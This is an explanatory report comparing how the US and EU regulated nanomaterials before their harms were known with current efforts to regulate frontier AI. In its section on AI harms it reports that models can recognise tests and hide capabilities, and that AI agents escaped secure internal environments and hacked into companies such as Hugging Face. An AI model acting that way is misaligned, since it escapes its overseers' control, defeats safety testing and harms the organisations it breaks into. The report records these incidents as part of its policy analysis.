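# What nanotechnology governance shows about regulating AI before its harms are characterised

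## What are nanomaterials, and why compare their regulation with that of AI?

Nanomaterials are made of particles or structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. A human hair is about 80,000 to 100,000 nanometres wide, according to *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Some particles of this size occur naturally or in smoke, but this report concerns engineered nanomaterials, which firms make small on purpose because size changes how a material behaves. From about 2004, governments in Europe and North America had to decide how to oversee these materials without knowing which of them were dangerous. Governments now face a similar decision about the most capable AI systems, and enough time has passed to count the results of the decisions on nanomaterials.

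### Why size changes a substance

When a solid is broken into smaller pieces, its total volume stays the same but its surface area grows. A cube one centimetre on a side has a surface area of 6 square centimetres. The same material divided into cubes 10 nanometres on a side has 600 square metres, more than the area of two tennis courts. A cube of side L has a surface-to-volume ratio of 6/L, so making the particles ten times smaller gives ten times as much surface area per gram.

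A solid reacts with its surroundings at its surface, where atoms have fewer neighbours to bond with than atoms in the interior. The smaller the particle, the larger the share of its atoms at the surface. If atoms sit a quarter of a nanometre apart in a simple grid, a cube 1,000 nanometres wide has about 0.15% of its atoms on the surface, a cube 10 nanometres wide has about 14%, and a cube 2 nanometres wide has more than half. A substance can therefore react or dissolve much faster as a nanoscale powder than as a lump, with no change in its chemical formula. Its optical properties can change too. Gold in a ring is yellow and almost inert, but a suspension of gold particles some 20 nanometres across looks red, and gold particles a few nanometres across can speed up chemical reactions.

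Many everyday products contain nanomaterials. Some sunscreens contain titanium dioxide or zinc oxide, which block ultraviolet light. At the nanoscale, the particles scatter little visible light, so the lotion looks clear on the skin. Some wound dressings and sports clothes contain silver particles, which release silver ions that kill bacteria. Car tyres contain carbon black, a soot-like powder that strengthens the rubber. Manufacturers were using it long before the term "nanotechnology" existed.

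These products have little in common except the size of something inside them, which caused problems for regulators from the start. In *Settling into the midstream*, a review of nearly 90 scholarly papers on nanotechnology and governance, Bosso (2016) asked whether governments were trying to regulate small size itself, the differences between a nanoscale material such as silver and the same material in bulk, or how firms use the material. Bosso suspected that use would matter most, in which case "nano" would be a poor category for a rule.

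### Hazard, exposure and risk

Chemical regulation distinguishes hazard from risk, though everyday speech blurs the two. Hazard is the harm a substance can do to people or nature, exposure is how much of it reaches them, and risk combines both. Carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon, have the same hazard whether they sit in the resin of a tennis racket or in an open bag of dry powder. The risks differ greatly because the player breathes in almost none of them, while the factory worker who empties the bag may breathe in many.

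A regulator can therefore lower a risk without knowing the hazard, by cutting exposure. EPA has done this with new nanomaterials by limiting their uses and their release into the environment, and by requiring protective equipment and engineering controls in workplaces. It has also ordered firms to run tests to find out what the hazard is, which takes longer.

A characterised harm is one whose cause, size and likelihood regulators know well enough to set a limit or a test. For example, doctors know how carbon monoxide starves the body of oxygen and how the effect grows with concentration and time, so governments can set workplace limits and a cheap alarm can sound before the air becomes deadly. Regulators lacked this knowledge about nanomaterials as a group. EPA's *Fact Sheet* on nanoscale materials, which accompanied a 2017 reporting rule, lists the open problems as identifying and characterising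 the substances, understanding what their new properties mean for health and the environment, and agreeing on methods for testing them. Agreed methods matter because, without them, two laboratories can study the same powder and produce results that nobody can compare.

### The two chemicals laws

The United States and the European Union first regulated nanomaterials under their existing chemicals laws rather than under laws specific to nanomaterials. The two chemicals laws start from different assumptions about who must produce the evidence.

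EPA administers the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals, which Congress passed in 1976. The law treats new and existing chemicals differently. A company that wants to make a new chemical must first notify EPA, which reviews the substance before it reaches the market and can allow limited manufacture on conditions. Existing chemicals are those on EPA's inventory of substances already in commerce. Companies may keep making them, and EPA has to act first if it wants to restrict one or learn more about it. In 2016 Congress kept this division but strengthened the review of new chemicals. EPA must now reach a finding on each one before manufacture starts, whereas previously a company could go ahead if the agency had not acted within a set period.

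The division between new and existing chemicals matters a great deal for nanomaterials, because TSCA defines a substance by molecular identity, not size. EPA treats carbon nanotubes as new chemicals. Nanoscale silver or titanium dioxide has the same molecular identity as the bulk material, so it generally counts as an existing chemical and doesn't go through the review for new ones, even though firms make it for its novel behaviour. To learn about nanomaterials already on the market, EPA had to write the 2017 rule, which required companies to report once on what they made, how much, how people might be exposed to it, and what health and safety data they already held.

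The EU regulates chemicals under the Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals regulation, or REACH, in force since 2007. Its central rule is titled "no data, no market". Ireland's Health and Safety Authority explains in *Registration* that a company that makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance a year must, unless an exemption applies, collect information on its properties and uses, assess its hazards and potential risks, and send the results to the European Chemicals Agency before selling it. Companies must provide more data for larger tonnages. The rule covers both old and new substances, though companies had until 2018 to register the older ones. REACH therefore places the burden of missing evidence, in principle, on the company, whereas TSCA places it on the government for existing chemicals.

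In practice the gap between the two laws is narrower. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background note for environment ministers, cites 2,603 inspections across 29 European countries in which one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the registration it needed. Both laws also set thresholds by weight, which suits nanomaterials badly. A few kilograms of a nanoscale powder can have more reactive surface than a tonne of coarse grains, yet a company that makes less than a tonne of a substance a year doesn't have to register it under REACH. EPA's regular survey of chemical production starts at 25,000 pounds, about 11 tonnes. EPA evidently recognised the problem, since its 2017 rule on nanomaterials applied at any volume.

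### The Collingridge dilemma

The general problem facing regulators is older than nanotechnology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the technology scholar David Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, society must know that they exist or are coming and be able to change the technology. Society can rarely do both at once. Early on, while change is still possible, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify intervening, and by the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

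Collingridge's example was the car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people in 1908 could have changed how cars were built and used, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Those harms are now well known, but they are hard to undo because the technology is entrenched. Other technologies come to depend on it, so changing it means changing them as well. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes another source of entrenchment, the constituencies that gather around a technology and have an interest in its continuing.

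Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. He thought that decision-makers in a technology's early years work under ignorance, which is worse than ordinary uncertainty because they cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. He advised them to prefer "corrigible" decisions, meaning ones whose mistakes can be found quickly and corrected at little expense. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but skip most of his constructive advice, including keeping several technical options open and favouring many small units over a few very large ones.

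Croy's objection to the advice is serious. Keeping a technology correctable costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring for it either, so choosing a correctable path depends on the foresight that Collingridge ruled out. Croy concludes that prediction comes in degrees, and that most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late.

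Nanomaterials fit that description well. Bosso points out that their likely effects on health and the environment were variations on familiar problems, such as pollution and worker exposure, so regulators knew from the beginning which questions to ask. Much of their later work was an attempt to answer those questions while change was still easy.

### Chronology

- 2001: The US government forms the National Nanotechnology Initiative to coordinate federal research.
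- 2003: Congress passes the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act.
- July 2004: The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering publish their report on nanotechnologies in Britain.
- September 2006: The British government opens a voluntary reporting scheme for nanomaterials.
- June 2007: REACH enters into force.
- January 2008: EPA opens its own voluntary programme.
- October 2011: The European Commission recommends a definition of "nanomaterial".
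- January 2013: France's compulsory register takes effect.
- January 2017: EPA issues its one-time reporting rule.
- January 2020: REACH begins to require specific data on nanoforms, the nanoscale versions of a substance, which it distinguishes by size, shape and surface.
- October 2020: The Commission announces a revision of REACH.
- April 2026: The Commission abandons that revision for its current term.

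The last two entries are themselves a small example of entrenchment, in this case of a law. The revision was meant, among other things, to improve the quality of companies' registrations and simplify the system for restricting substances, but the Commission repeatedly postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), the EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first version in September 2025, and on 27 April 2026 Commissioner Roswall told members of the European Parliament that no proposal would follow. The reasons given in the Council's note are that the chemical industry is under strain from energy costs and foreign competition, and that reopening the law would leave companies uncertain for years. The Commission will instead adjust technical details through committees of national officials.

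Bosso had predicted something similar for the United States, where nanomaterials came under rules that officials had written some 40 years earlier for other chemicals. Well-organised interests could not agree on a replacement, and Bosso expected no fundamental reform without a crisis. Reform of some kind was possible, since the 2016 amendments to the Toxic Substances Control Act became law within weeks of the paper's acceptance. But a regulator who plans to start with a rough rule and fix it later should recognise that the fix may take decades.

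### Why compare them with AI

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, able to handle many kinds of task, and is among the most capable of its time. Laws mostly identify these models by the number of calculations used to train them.

Nanomaterials and AI are very different technologies, but several writers have compared how society handled them. One is Andrew Maynard, who co-chaired a US government working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects and wrote about the parallel in The Conversation. The pressures on officials look alike. Benefits were visible and near, while the risks were, in a phrase the US nanotechnology coordinating office used in 2010, "essentially theoretical". Most of the money went towards pursuing the benefits. Bosso reports that federal spending on the environmental, health and safety side of nanotechnology rose from $34.8 million in 2005 to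 $91.6 million in 2010, but that was still only about 5% of the $1.7 billion federal nanotechnology research budget for 2010.

Products containing nanomaterials were already on sale, so waiting for the research to finish risked exposing people to harm in the meantime. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) called for immediate research into how nanoparticles affect health and the environment, and recommended regulation to control exposure to them. Officials who followed this advice had to choose rules before they had evidence of which nanomaterials were harmful, a list of the products that contained them, or tests that laboratories agreed on. Legislators are now in much the same position with frontier AI, writing rules before its harms are characterised.

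## What was known about the harms, and how long did the evidence take?

The first danger the public associated with nanotechnology was hypothetical. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized robots that could copy themselves. If every robot made a copy of itself every 1,000 seconds, one robot would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. Drexler warned that if such machines escaped, they could consume the living world to make more of themselves, an outcome that became known as "grey goo".

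The idea reached a wide audience in April 2000, when the computer researcher Bill Joy argued in Wired magazine that society should give up some technologies as too dangerous, including self-replicating nanomachines. McCray's *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 1* describes two later alarms. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) was about a predatory swarm of nanobots, and in January 2003 the ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified food, published a hostile report on the whole field. These alarms all concerned hypothetical technology, but McCray credits them, more than anything from a laboratory, with putting health and the environment on officials' agenda. In 2001, less than 1% of the $464 million that the US government allocated to nanotechnology went to the Environmental Protection Agency. By 2003, the people running the programme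 could no longer ignore health and the environment.

Official reports then focused on materials that already existed. The Royal Society's 2004 report dealt with grey goo in an annex and found no evidence that anyone could build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. Drexler co-wrote a paper the same year arguing that molecular manufacturing would not need them. The Royal Society was more concerned about particles that workers might inhale, and it recommended that factories and laboratories treat manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes as if they were hazardous. Toxicologists could draw on decades of research into what mineral dust, asbestos and polluted air do to the lungs.

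### Carbon nanotubes and asbestos

Carbon nanotubes worried toxicologists because they are shaped like asbestos fibres and can be hundreds of times longer than they are wide. Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the thin membrane that lines the chest and abdomen. *Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium*, a 2010 review, explains why length might matter. Immune cells called macrophages normally swallow and clear foreign particles, but they cannot stretch around a fibre longer than about 15 to 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The failed attempt, called "frustrated phagocytosis", leads to inflammation.

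If this explanation was right, long nanotubes should behave like long asbestos fibres, and short ones should do little harm. Craig Poland and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh tested this prediction in 2008. *Mesothelioma* (Jaurand, Renier and Daubriac, 2009) describes the design. The researchers used four samples of multi-walled nanotubes, which are made of cylinders nested inside one another. Two samples contained many long fibres, one contained short fibres, and one contained tangled tubes. For comparison, they used long and short samples of amosite, a type of asbestos, and carbon black, a form of carbon without fibres. They injected 50 micrograms of nanotubes per mouse into the abdominal cavity, whose lining resembles that of the chest, and looked for damage after one day and after seven.

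Only the long nanotubes and the long asbestos caused inflammation and granulomas, which are clumps of immune cells that form around material the body cannot remove. In the two long nanotube samples, 24% and 84% of the fibres were longer than 15 micrometres, compared with about 50% of the long asbestos fibres and under 5% of the short asbestos fibres.

The experiment showed a hazard but did not establish the risk. Science News' *Asbestos-like nanotubes* noted that injection gave the fibres direct access to the vulnerable tissue, whereas inhaled fibres would have to reach it from inside the lung. According to National Geographic's *Carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos*, nobody yet knew whether enough nanotubes could get there, or whether the damage in the mice would eventually become cancer.

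The first cancer studies were hard to interpret. Jaurand and colleagues describe one in which researchers injected nanotubes from the Japanese company Mitsui into mice with a mutation that makes them prone to cancer. Mesotheliomas appeared both in mice given nanotubes and in mice given asbestos, but critics objected to the high dose, the choice of mice and the use of injection. In another study, six of seven rats developed mesothelioma within a year of having nanotubes injected into the scrotum. None of the five untreated rats did, but neither did any of the seven rats given asbestos. Because asbestos is a known carcinogen, it is hard to say how well this method measures the danger of other materials.

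### From animal results to a workplace limit

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which recommends workplace limits but cannot enforce them, issued its recommendations for nanomaterials before the question of cancer was settled. It relied on studies in which nanotubes had caused inflammation and scarring in animals' lungs. CDC's *To protect worker health NIOSH recommends new exposure levels for nanomaterials* (2013) reports that NIOSH applied these results to people because workers in other dusty jobs had developed similar lung damage.

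In April 2013, NIOSH's *Current Intelligence Bulletin 65* recommended a limit of 1 microgram of nanotubes or nanofibres per cubic metre of air, averaged over an eight-hour shift. A worker breathes roughly 10 cubic metres of air in a shift, so the limit allows about 10 micrograms a day. Poland's team had given each mouse five times that amount in a single injection. The bulletin's cover shows a microscope image, taken from a 2010 paper, of a nanotube poking through the surface of a lung into the space around it, which bears on one of the questions Poland's team had left open.

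NIOSH had proposed a limit of 7 micrograms in a 2010 draft because, according to OHS Online (2013), that was the lowest level its measuring method could reliably quantify. NIOSH acknowledged in the draft that workers exposed at that level for a whole career might still develop early lung disease, and it lowered the limit once sampling and analysis had improved.

In October 2014, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, assessed whether carbon nanotubes can cause cancer. Its expert panels judge hazard rather than risk, meaning whether something can cause cancer at all, not how likely it is to do so. IARC's *Some Nanomaterials and Some Fibres* (2017) reports that the panel classified one multi-walled nanotube, MWCNT-7, as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" based on results in animals. The panel found all other multi-walled nanotubes, and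 all single-walled ones, "not classifiable". It had no data on cancer in people.

Poland's experiment came four years after the Royal Society's report, the US limit five years after that, and the IARC decision a year later. After that decade of work, IARC had classified only one product, and only as "possibly" carcinogenic. Progress has been no faster since. *Advisory Group recommendations on priorities for the IARC Monographs* (Berrington de González, Masten and colleagues, 2024) gave multi-walled nanotubes high priority for re-evaluation because of new evidence from animals and on mechanisms. It gave the same priority to a plasticiser, butyl benzyl phthalate, which IARC reviewed in June 2026. However, IARC's list of meetings up to October 2027 includes none on nanotubes (IARC, 2026), so a second decision will come at least 13 years after the first. A review by Ahmed, Naiki-Ito and colleagues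 (2025) describes the carcinogenic potential of thick rigid and thin flexible multi-walled nanotubes as "not well defined".

### What it would have cost to test everything

Nanotubes were only one family of nanomaterials. *The impact of toxicity testing costs on nanomaterial Regulation* (Choi, Ramachandran and Kandlikar, 2009) estimated what it would take to test every nanomaterial then existing in the United States. According to Nanowerk's *Calculating the costs of testing for nanotechnology risks* (2009), the researchers gathered data on the size and research spending of 329 American firms and took the price of each test from figures for REACH. Because firms did not publish what they spent on studying hazards, the researchers assumed a figure for firms of each size.

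The estimated cost of testing was between $249 million and $1.18 billion. The low figure assumes that most nanomaterials are fairly safe and need only simple screening, and the high figure assumes that all of them need long-term animal studies. At the assumed rate of spending, testing could take up to 53 years, until 2062.

That number depends mostly on how much is spent each year. If the longest time goes with the largest bill, industry would be spending about $22 million a year on testing. Spending more each year would shorten the wait, though not below the time the animal studies themselves take. The largest bill was also less than the US government's nanotechnology research budget for 2010 alone, so the country could have afforded the tests, but nobody was responsible for paying for them. Nanowerk (2009) noted in an earlier item on the study that the agencies lacked the money to do the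 testing and that firms did not have to tell them what they knew about toxicity or exposure.

Choi and colleagues recommended tiered testing, in which regulators would use existing information on toxicity and exposure to pick out the materials that needed the most rigorous tests, and give the rest cheaper tests. Technology Law Source's *The Impact of Toxicity Testing Costs on Nanomaterial Regulation* (2009) quotes their estimate that a less stringent but still cautious approach would cut total costs by about 40%. But a regulator has to know something about a material before deciding that rigorous testing can wait.

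### Why laboratories disagreed

More testing alone would not have settled the matter, because laboratories studying what seemed to be the same material often got different results. Some of the differences came from how they prepared it. Nanotubes clump together, so researchers often add chemicals to keep them apart in liquid, and those chemicals can change the surface that cells are exposed to. Jaurand and colleagues cite an experiment on human cancer cells in which one batch of raw nanotubes was less toxic when well dispersed than when clumped into thick ropes. The route into the body also mattered. Mice that inhaled single-walled nanotubes for four days had stronger effects than mice that had a suspension placed in their throats, and only the mice that inhaled them developed mutations in a gene linked to cancer. *Potential Occupational Risks Associated with Pulmonary Toxicity of Carbon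 Nanotubes* (Manke, Luanpitpong and Rojanasakul, 2014) lists dispersion, surface treatment and particle size among the properties that can significantly change how toxic a nanotube is to the lungs.

Laboratories also needed to agree on how to measure a dose. Toxicologists usually measure it by weight, which doesn't account for the larger surface area of finer particles. *Applying Translational Science Approaches to Protect Workers Exposed to Nanomaterials* describes how rats developed lung tumours after breathing ordinary fine particles of titanium dioxide at 250 milligrams per cubic metre, a very heavy dose, and nanoscale particles at only 10. Measured by weight, the two sizes looked like different substances, but when researchers measured the dose by surface area, titanium dioxide and similar dusts of both sizes followed a consistent pattern.

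Poor descriptions of samples made it harder still to reconcile results. Poland's team, the mouse cancer study and the rat cancer study all used Mitsui nanotubes, but the reported lengths given by Jaurand and colleagues differ widely. The average was 40 to 50 micrometres in Poland's sample, while only 27% of the tubes in the mouse study were longer than 5 micrometres and most in the rat study were between 1 and 4. The animals with the most tumours had received some of the shortest fibres, even though length was thought to make nanotubes dangerous. A regulator reading the three papers could not have told whether the batches differed or the laboratories had measured them differently.

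### The OECD's testing programme

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members include most rich countries, was well suited to resolving this because its members agree on standard methods for testing chemicals and must recognise tests done to those standards in each other's laboratories. In 2006 it set up a working party on nanomaterials. *EU Regulation of Nanobiocides* recounts the working party's 2009 review of 24 standard tests for harm to wildlife. The tests' basic principles were sound, but all 24 gave too little guidance on the points laboratories had been disagreeing about: how to describe the sample, prepare it, check that it stayed stable during the test and measure the dose.

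The OECD also organised a large testing programme. Its original list had 14 types of nanomaterial, and according to *Physico-chemical properties of manufactured nanomaterials*, the programme tested 11, for 59 properties and effects. It had to test the methods at the same time as the materials. *25 years of research and regulation*, a 2025 review, lists finding out whether the standard guidelines worked for nanomaterials and how to prepare samples among the programme's aims.

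This lowered the quality of the data. *Towards harmonisation of testing of nanomaterials for EU regulatory requirements* (2023) reports that several researchers later found shortcomings that limit how far regulators can use the results directly in risk assessment. It adds that the programme still taught regulators a good deal about how to assess nanomaterials. *Nanoparticles in Construction Materials and Other Applications, and Implications of Nanoparticle Use* mentions that intellectual property protection also delayed reporting.

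In 2013 the OECD concluded that the usual ways of testing chemicals generally suited nanomaterials, provided that regulators adapted them. *Regulatory landscape of nanotechnology and nanoplastics from a global perspective* records that the OECD adopted a new guideline in 2017 on how nanomaterials disperse in water, revised its 28-day and 90-day inhalation tests in 2018, and issued guidance on testing in water and sediment in 2020. The 2017 guideline, a standard method for one of the basic problems, came eleven years after the working party was founded. In March 2026, *Industrial Adoption of Carbon Nanotubes* still described the toxicology as conflicting and the safety assessments as lacking standards.

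### What the evidence shows in 2026

The strongest evidence of harm is for long, rigid carbon nanotubes. One type, MWCNT-7, causes cancer in rodents, and several other types inflame and scar their lungs. Stiffness seems to matter as well as length. *Do Carbon Nanotubes and Asbestos Fibers Exhibit Common Toxicity Mechanisms?*, a 2022 review, describes an experiment in which long, rod-like nanotubes inflamed the lungs of mice considerably more than either asbestos or long, tangled nanotubes did.

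The evidence on other common nanomaterials is less clear. Berrington de González and colleagues gave medium priority to a first IARC review of one nanoscale form of titanium dioxide, and saw no reason to revisit the classification of carbon black at any size. OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026), which covers the year to June 2025, reports that Canada was still assessing the risks of nanoscale zinc oxide and titanium dioxide. The EU was still evaluating nanoscale zinc oxide and checking whether companies had submitted adequate data on titanium dioxide. Regulators have restricted some uses of these materials without waiting for such assessments to finish.

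No study has documented widespread disease among people who work with nanomaterials or use products that contain them. Workers have been studied more than consumers. Schubauer-Berigan, Dahm and colleagues (2018), in *Association of pulmonary, cardiovascular, and hematologic metrics with carbon nanotube and nanofiber exposure*, examined 108 people at 12 American sites between 2012 and 2014. They found nanotubes or nanofibres in the sputum of 16 of the 90 people who gave a sample, so some of the material was getting into people's airways. Levels in the air were mostly low, and only seven people exceeded the NIOSH limit. Exposure was not linked to lung function, but it was linked to more respiratory allergies and a faster resting heart rate, though the researchers cautioned that nanotubes might not be the cause.

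Two studies elsewhere give more reason for concern. *Club Cells* describes a study of 124 workers who handled various nanomaterials and 77 who did not, at 14 factories in Taiwan. After six months, markers of lung damage differed between the groups. *Worse pulmonary function in association with cumulative exposure to nanomaterials* reports that association among workers in Italy, Spain and Switzerland. However, a change in a marker or breathing test is not the same as disease, and workers in these industries also breathe other dusts.

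The absence of cancer cases is weak evidence of safety, because mesothelioma usually appears decades after a person first inhales asbestos. The people in the American study had worked with nanotubes for an average of four years. In 2020, *Physicochemical characterization and genotoxicity of the broad class of carbon nanotubes* put the average worker's total exposure at just under ten years, and described the effects so far as generally mild and inconsistent across studies. If nanotubes cause mesothelioma in people, most cases would not have appeared yet.

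There is even less evidence about consumers, because researchers have hardly measured their exposure. Most nanotubes in products sit inside a solid such as a plastic or a battery, so they are most likely to escape when someone breaks the product up. The OECD document describes an Austrian laboratory test in which shredding lithium-ion batteries released single-walled nanotubes, though at concentrations below the American limit. Nobody had yet taken measurements at a full-size recycling plant. The good record so far could mean that these materials are fairly safe in practice, that employers kept exposure low because toxicologists had warned them, or that the harm has not had time to appear.

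### Evidence of harm from AI

Some harms from AI are already better documented than any harm to people from nanomaterials. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published before December 2025, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They found ample evidence that people use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, and that criminals and state-linked hackers use it in cyberattacks. But there is little systematic data on how common or severe the scams and fake images are, so these harms are only partly characterised.

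Evidence on the more extreme risks comes largely from tests of what models can do. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Like an injection of nanotubes into a mouse, such a test can reveal a hazard without showing how often the harm would occur. A would-be attacker also needs materials and equipment, and Bengio and colleagues say it is difficult to assess how much of an obstacle these still are. Testing models also presents a problem that toxicologists did not have with nanomaterials, because models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to do this, which could allow a dangerous capability to go unnoticed.

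The evidence on loss of control has changed most since the report came out. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control altogether, although Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI in November over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the one at Hugging Face. California has yet to prove its case, and a break-in falls short of the scenario that Bengio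 and colleagues had in mind, in which nobody has a clear way to regain control.

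## How many firms reported when governments asked them to volunteer?

Regulators could not sensibly decide which nanomaterials to test first without knowing which ones firms were making and what those firms had already learned about them. Nobody had a list, so in the summer of 2005 Britain's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) spent £39,329 on compiling one. Defra's *A scoping study into the manufacture and use of nanomaterials* had to rely mostly on company websites, product literature and personal contacts, because no law required firms to disclose that they made or used nanomaterials. It identified only a handful of manufacturers in Britain, and some companies on published lists of nanotechnology firms appeared to sell products with larger particles. It strongly recommended a register, run either by industry as a voluntary scheme or by the government.

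Britain and the United States each started with a voluntary stewardship programme, which invites firms to report or test without requiring them to.

### The British scheme

In March 2006 Defra sent its proposal to more than 120 interested organisations, and 37 people or groups replied. Some wanted a compulsory scheme, so that the firms taking part would be representative. Defra (2006) answered that it did not have enough evidence to justify compulsion, although the purpose of the scheme was to collect evidence. It promised to act "in the most rapid manner possible" if a need for further controls became apparent during the scheme's two years. This was a mandatory backstop (a compulsory rule that applies if voluntary action falls short) only in the loosest sense, because it depended on evidence of a need for controls and not on the number of firms that took part.

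The scheme was broad, covering any engineered nanomaterial that was not fixed in a solid and had at least two dimensions up to 200 nanometres, twice the usual upper limit. Defra invited universities and waste handlers to take part, as well as manufacturers, importers and users. It set no minimum quantity, partly because respondents had pointed out that the government was "unlikely to be overwhelmed by data submissions". The form was long, but firms could fill in as much of it as they liked, and Defra promised to keep the data confidential.

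When the scheme opened in September 2006, the minister responsible, Lord Rooker, told Chemistry World that it was "critical that as many companies and organizations as possible get involved". Lynn Bergeson, an American chemicals lawyer, tracked the submissions in a series of short notes. By April 2007 Defra had received six, four from industry and two from academia, and believed more were coming (*Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). Three more arrived, but *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance*, from October 2007, reports a quarter with no submissions. The next two quarters brought none either. In May 2008 the total was still nine, according to *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, and Defra was arranging a telephone survey in which it would offer firms advice and site visits to help them report.

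Two more submissions came in from companies before the scheme closed in September 2008, for a final total of 11. That count comes from *Nano reporting goes mandatory* (2009) by Richard Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American campaign group. The OECD's *Information Gathering Schemes on Nanomaterials* (2011), which compares nine national surveys, lists only eight British respondents. It does not explain the difference, but an organisation could make more than one submission, so eight organisations may have made all 11.

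It is hard to turn 11 submissions into a response rate. The 2005 study profiled 15 significant companies. In 2012–13 the Environment Agency surveyed 268 organisations, and 66 confirmed that they made, used or distributed nanomaterials (Bergeson 2013, *UK Creates List of Nano Stakeholders*). If the nine submissions from industry came from nine different firms, that is equal to 60% of the earlier count and 14% of the later one. The earlier count left out many firms that used nanomaterials, and the later one covers the industry more than four years after the scheme closed. British officials told the OECD that the response was "very low", meaning below 20%.

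The data firms sent in about carbon nanotubes did help officials respond to the risks of nanotubes entering the country. Officials also concluded that cerium oxide, which one British firm sold as a diesel additive, posed no threat to health or the environment. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the scheme, because only one British respondent reported cerium oxide, and the OECD's tables list data on its human toxicity but none on harm to wildlife.

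### The American programme

EPA took longer to begin. It held its first public meeting on a voluntary programme in June 2005 but did not open the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program until 28 January 2008. Denison, who sat on the committee that advised EPA in 2005, recalls in *Nano Confessions* that the advisers wanted EPA to prepare compulsory reporting rules at the same time, as a backstop, and to limit the first part of the programme to six months. In the launch notice, *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008), EPA set a six-month target for reports and warned that it would consider the response when deciding whether to use its compulsory powers. But it prepared no rule in advance, and said only that it would "continue to consider" those powers.

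The programme had two parts. Under the Basic Program, EPA asked firms for what they already knew, or could reasonably find out, about each nanomaterial. This included its physical and chemical properties, its hazards and uses, how people or the environment might be exposed to it, and how the firm controlled the risks. Firms did not have to run new tests or use EPA's form.

Under the In-Depth Program, firms would sponsor new tests on a smaller set of representative materials. EPA and the sponsor would review the existing data, agree on what was missing and draw up a plan. The plan might cover toxicity, the material's behaviour in the environment, exposure measurements, or how well protective equipment worked.

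To recruit participants, EPA approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations through letters, phone calls and meetings, and its staff gave presentations at more than 30 events. EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) records that 16 companies and trade associations had reported on 91 nanomaterials by the July 2008 deadline. By 8 December, 29 had reported on 123 nanomaterials, and seven more companies had promised to report. The programme ended in January 2010, and the OECD later put the total number of respondents at 31, so most of the seven apparently never reported. That total is less than a fifth of the number of organisations EPA had approached, and some of the 31 may have reported without being approached.

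The OECD notes that a single company submitted 58 of the materials, all used only in research and development. This was evidently Strem Chemicals, whose dozens of entries in EPA's list of participants include sugar-coated gold nanoparticles and gold triangles. The other 28 participants had reported about 65 materials by December 2008, or little more than two each.

Most submissions described a material's properties, its actual or planned uses, the basics of how the firm made it, and the precautions the firm took. Very few included a study of the material's toxicity or of what happens to it in the environment. American officials later told the OECD that most companies were developing precautions based on "little, faulty or no data".

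Firms also submitted much of their information as confidential business information, on the condition that EPA not publish it. The public list of participants doesn't name any of Dow Chemical's three materials, and two companies kept their own names off it. Other firms disclosed more, and EPA's *Non-Confidential Submissions under the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* includes a 150-page document from Arkema, which made multi-walled carbon nanotubes. But EPA could not tell whether any participant had reported all of its nanomaterials.

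Only four companies joined the In-Depth Program: SouthWest NanoTechnologies, Swan Chemicals, Unidym and Selah Technologies. Their materials were all carbon nanotubes or carbon nanoparticles. At the time of the interim report, EPA had not yet worked out with them what to test. EPA concluded that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

### How much went unreported

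Few reports might have meant that few firms had anything to report. To find out, EPA had to estimate how many nanomaterials were on the American market. It knew of no complete list, so it used two incomplete ones. The website Nanowerk listed nanomaterials that suppliers offered for sale. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, kept an inventory of consumer products that their makers claimed, or seemed to claim, contained nanomaterials.

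EPA counted all sizes and shapes of a substance with the same molecular identity as one chemical. It considered only existing chemicals, which excluded carbon nanotubes and other materials that the Toxic Substances Control Act treats as new. EPA narrowed the 2,084 entries in Nanowerk's database to 1,332 materials based on 199 existing chemicals. Many of these materials were probably available only for research or made to order, so EPA treated a chemical as commercially relevant only if the database had at least five forms of it, which left about 55 chemicals. From the Wilson Center's inventory, EPA counted any chemical found in at least one product. It could identify or reasonably guess the nanomaterial in 467 of the 606 products, which yielded 48 chemicals.

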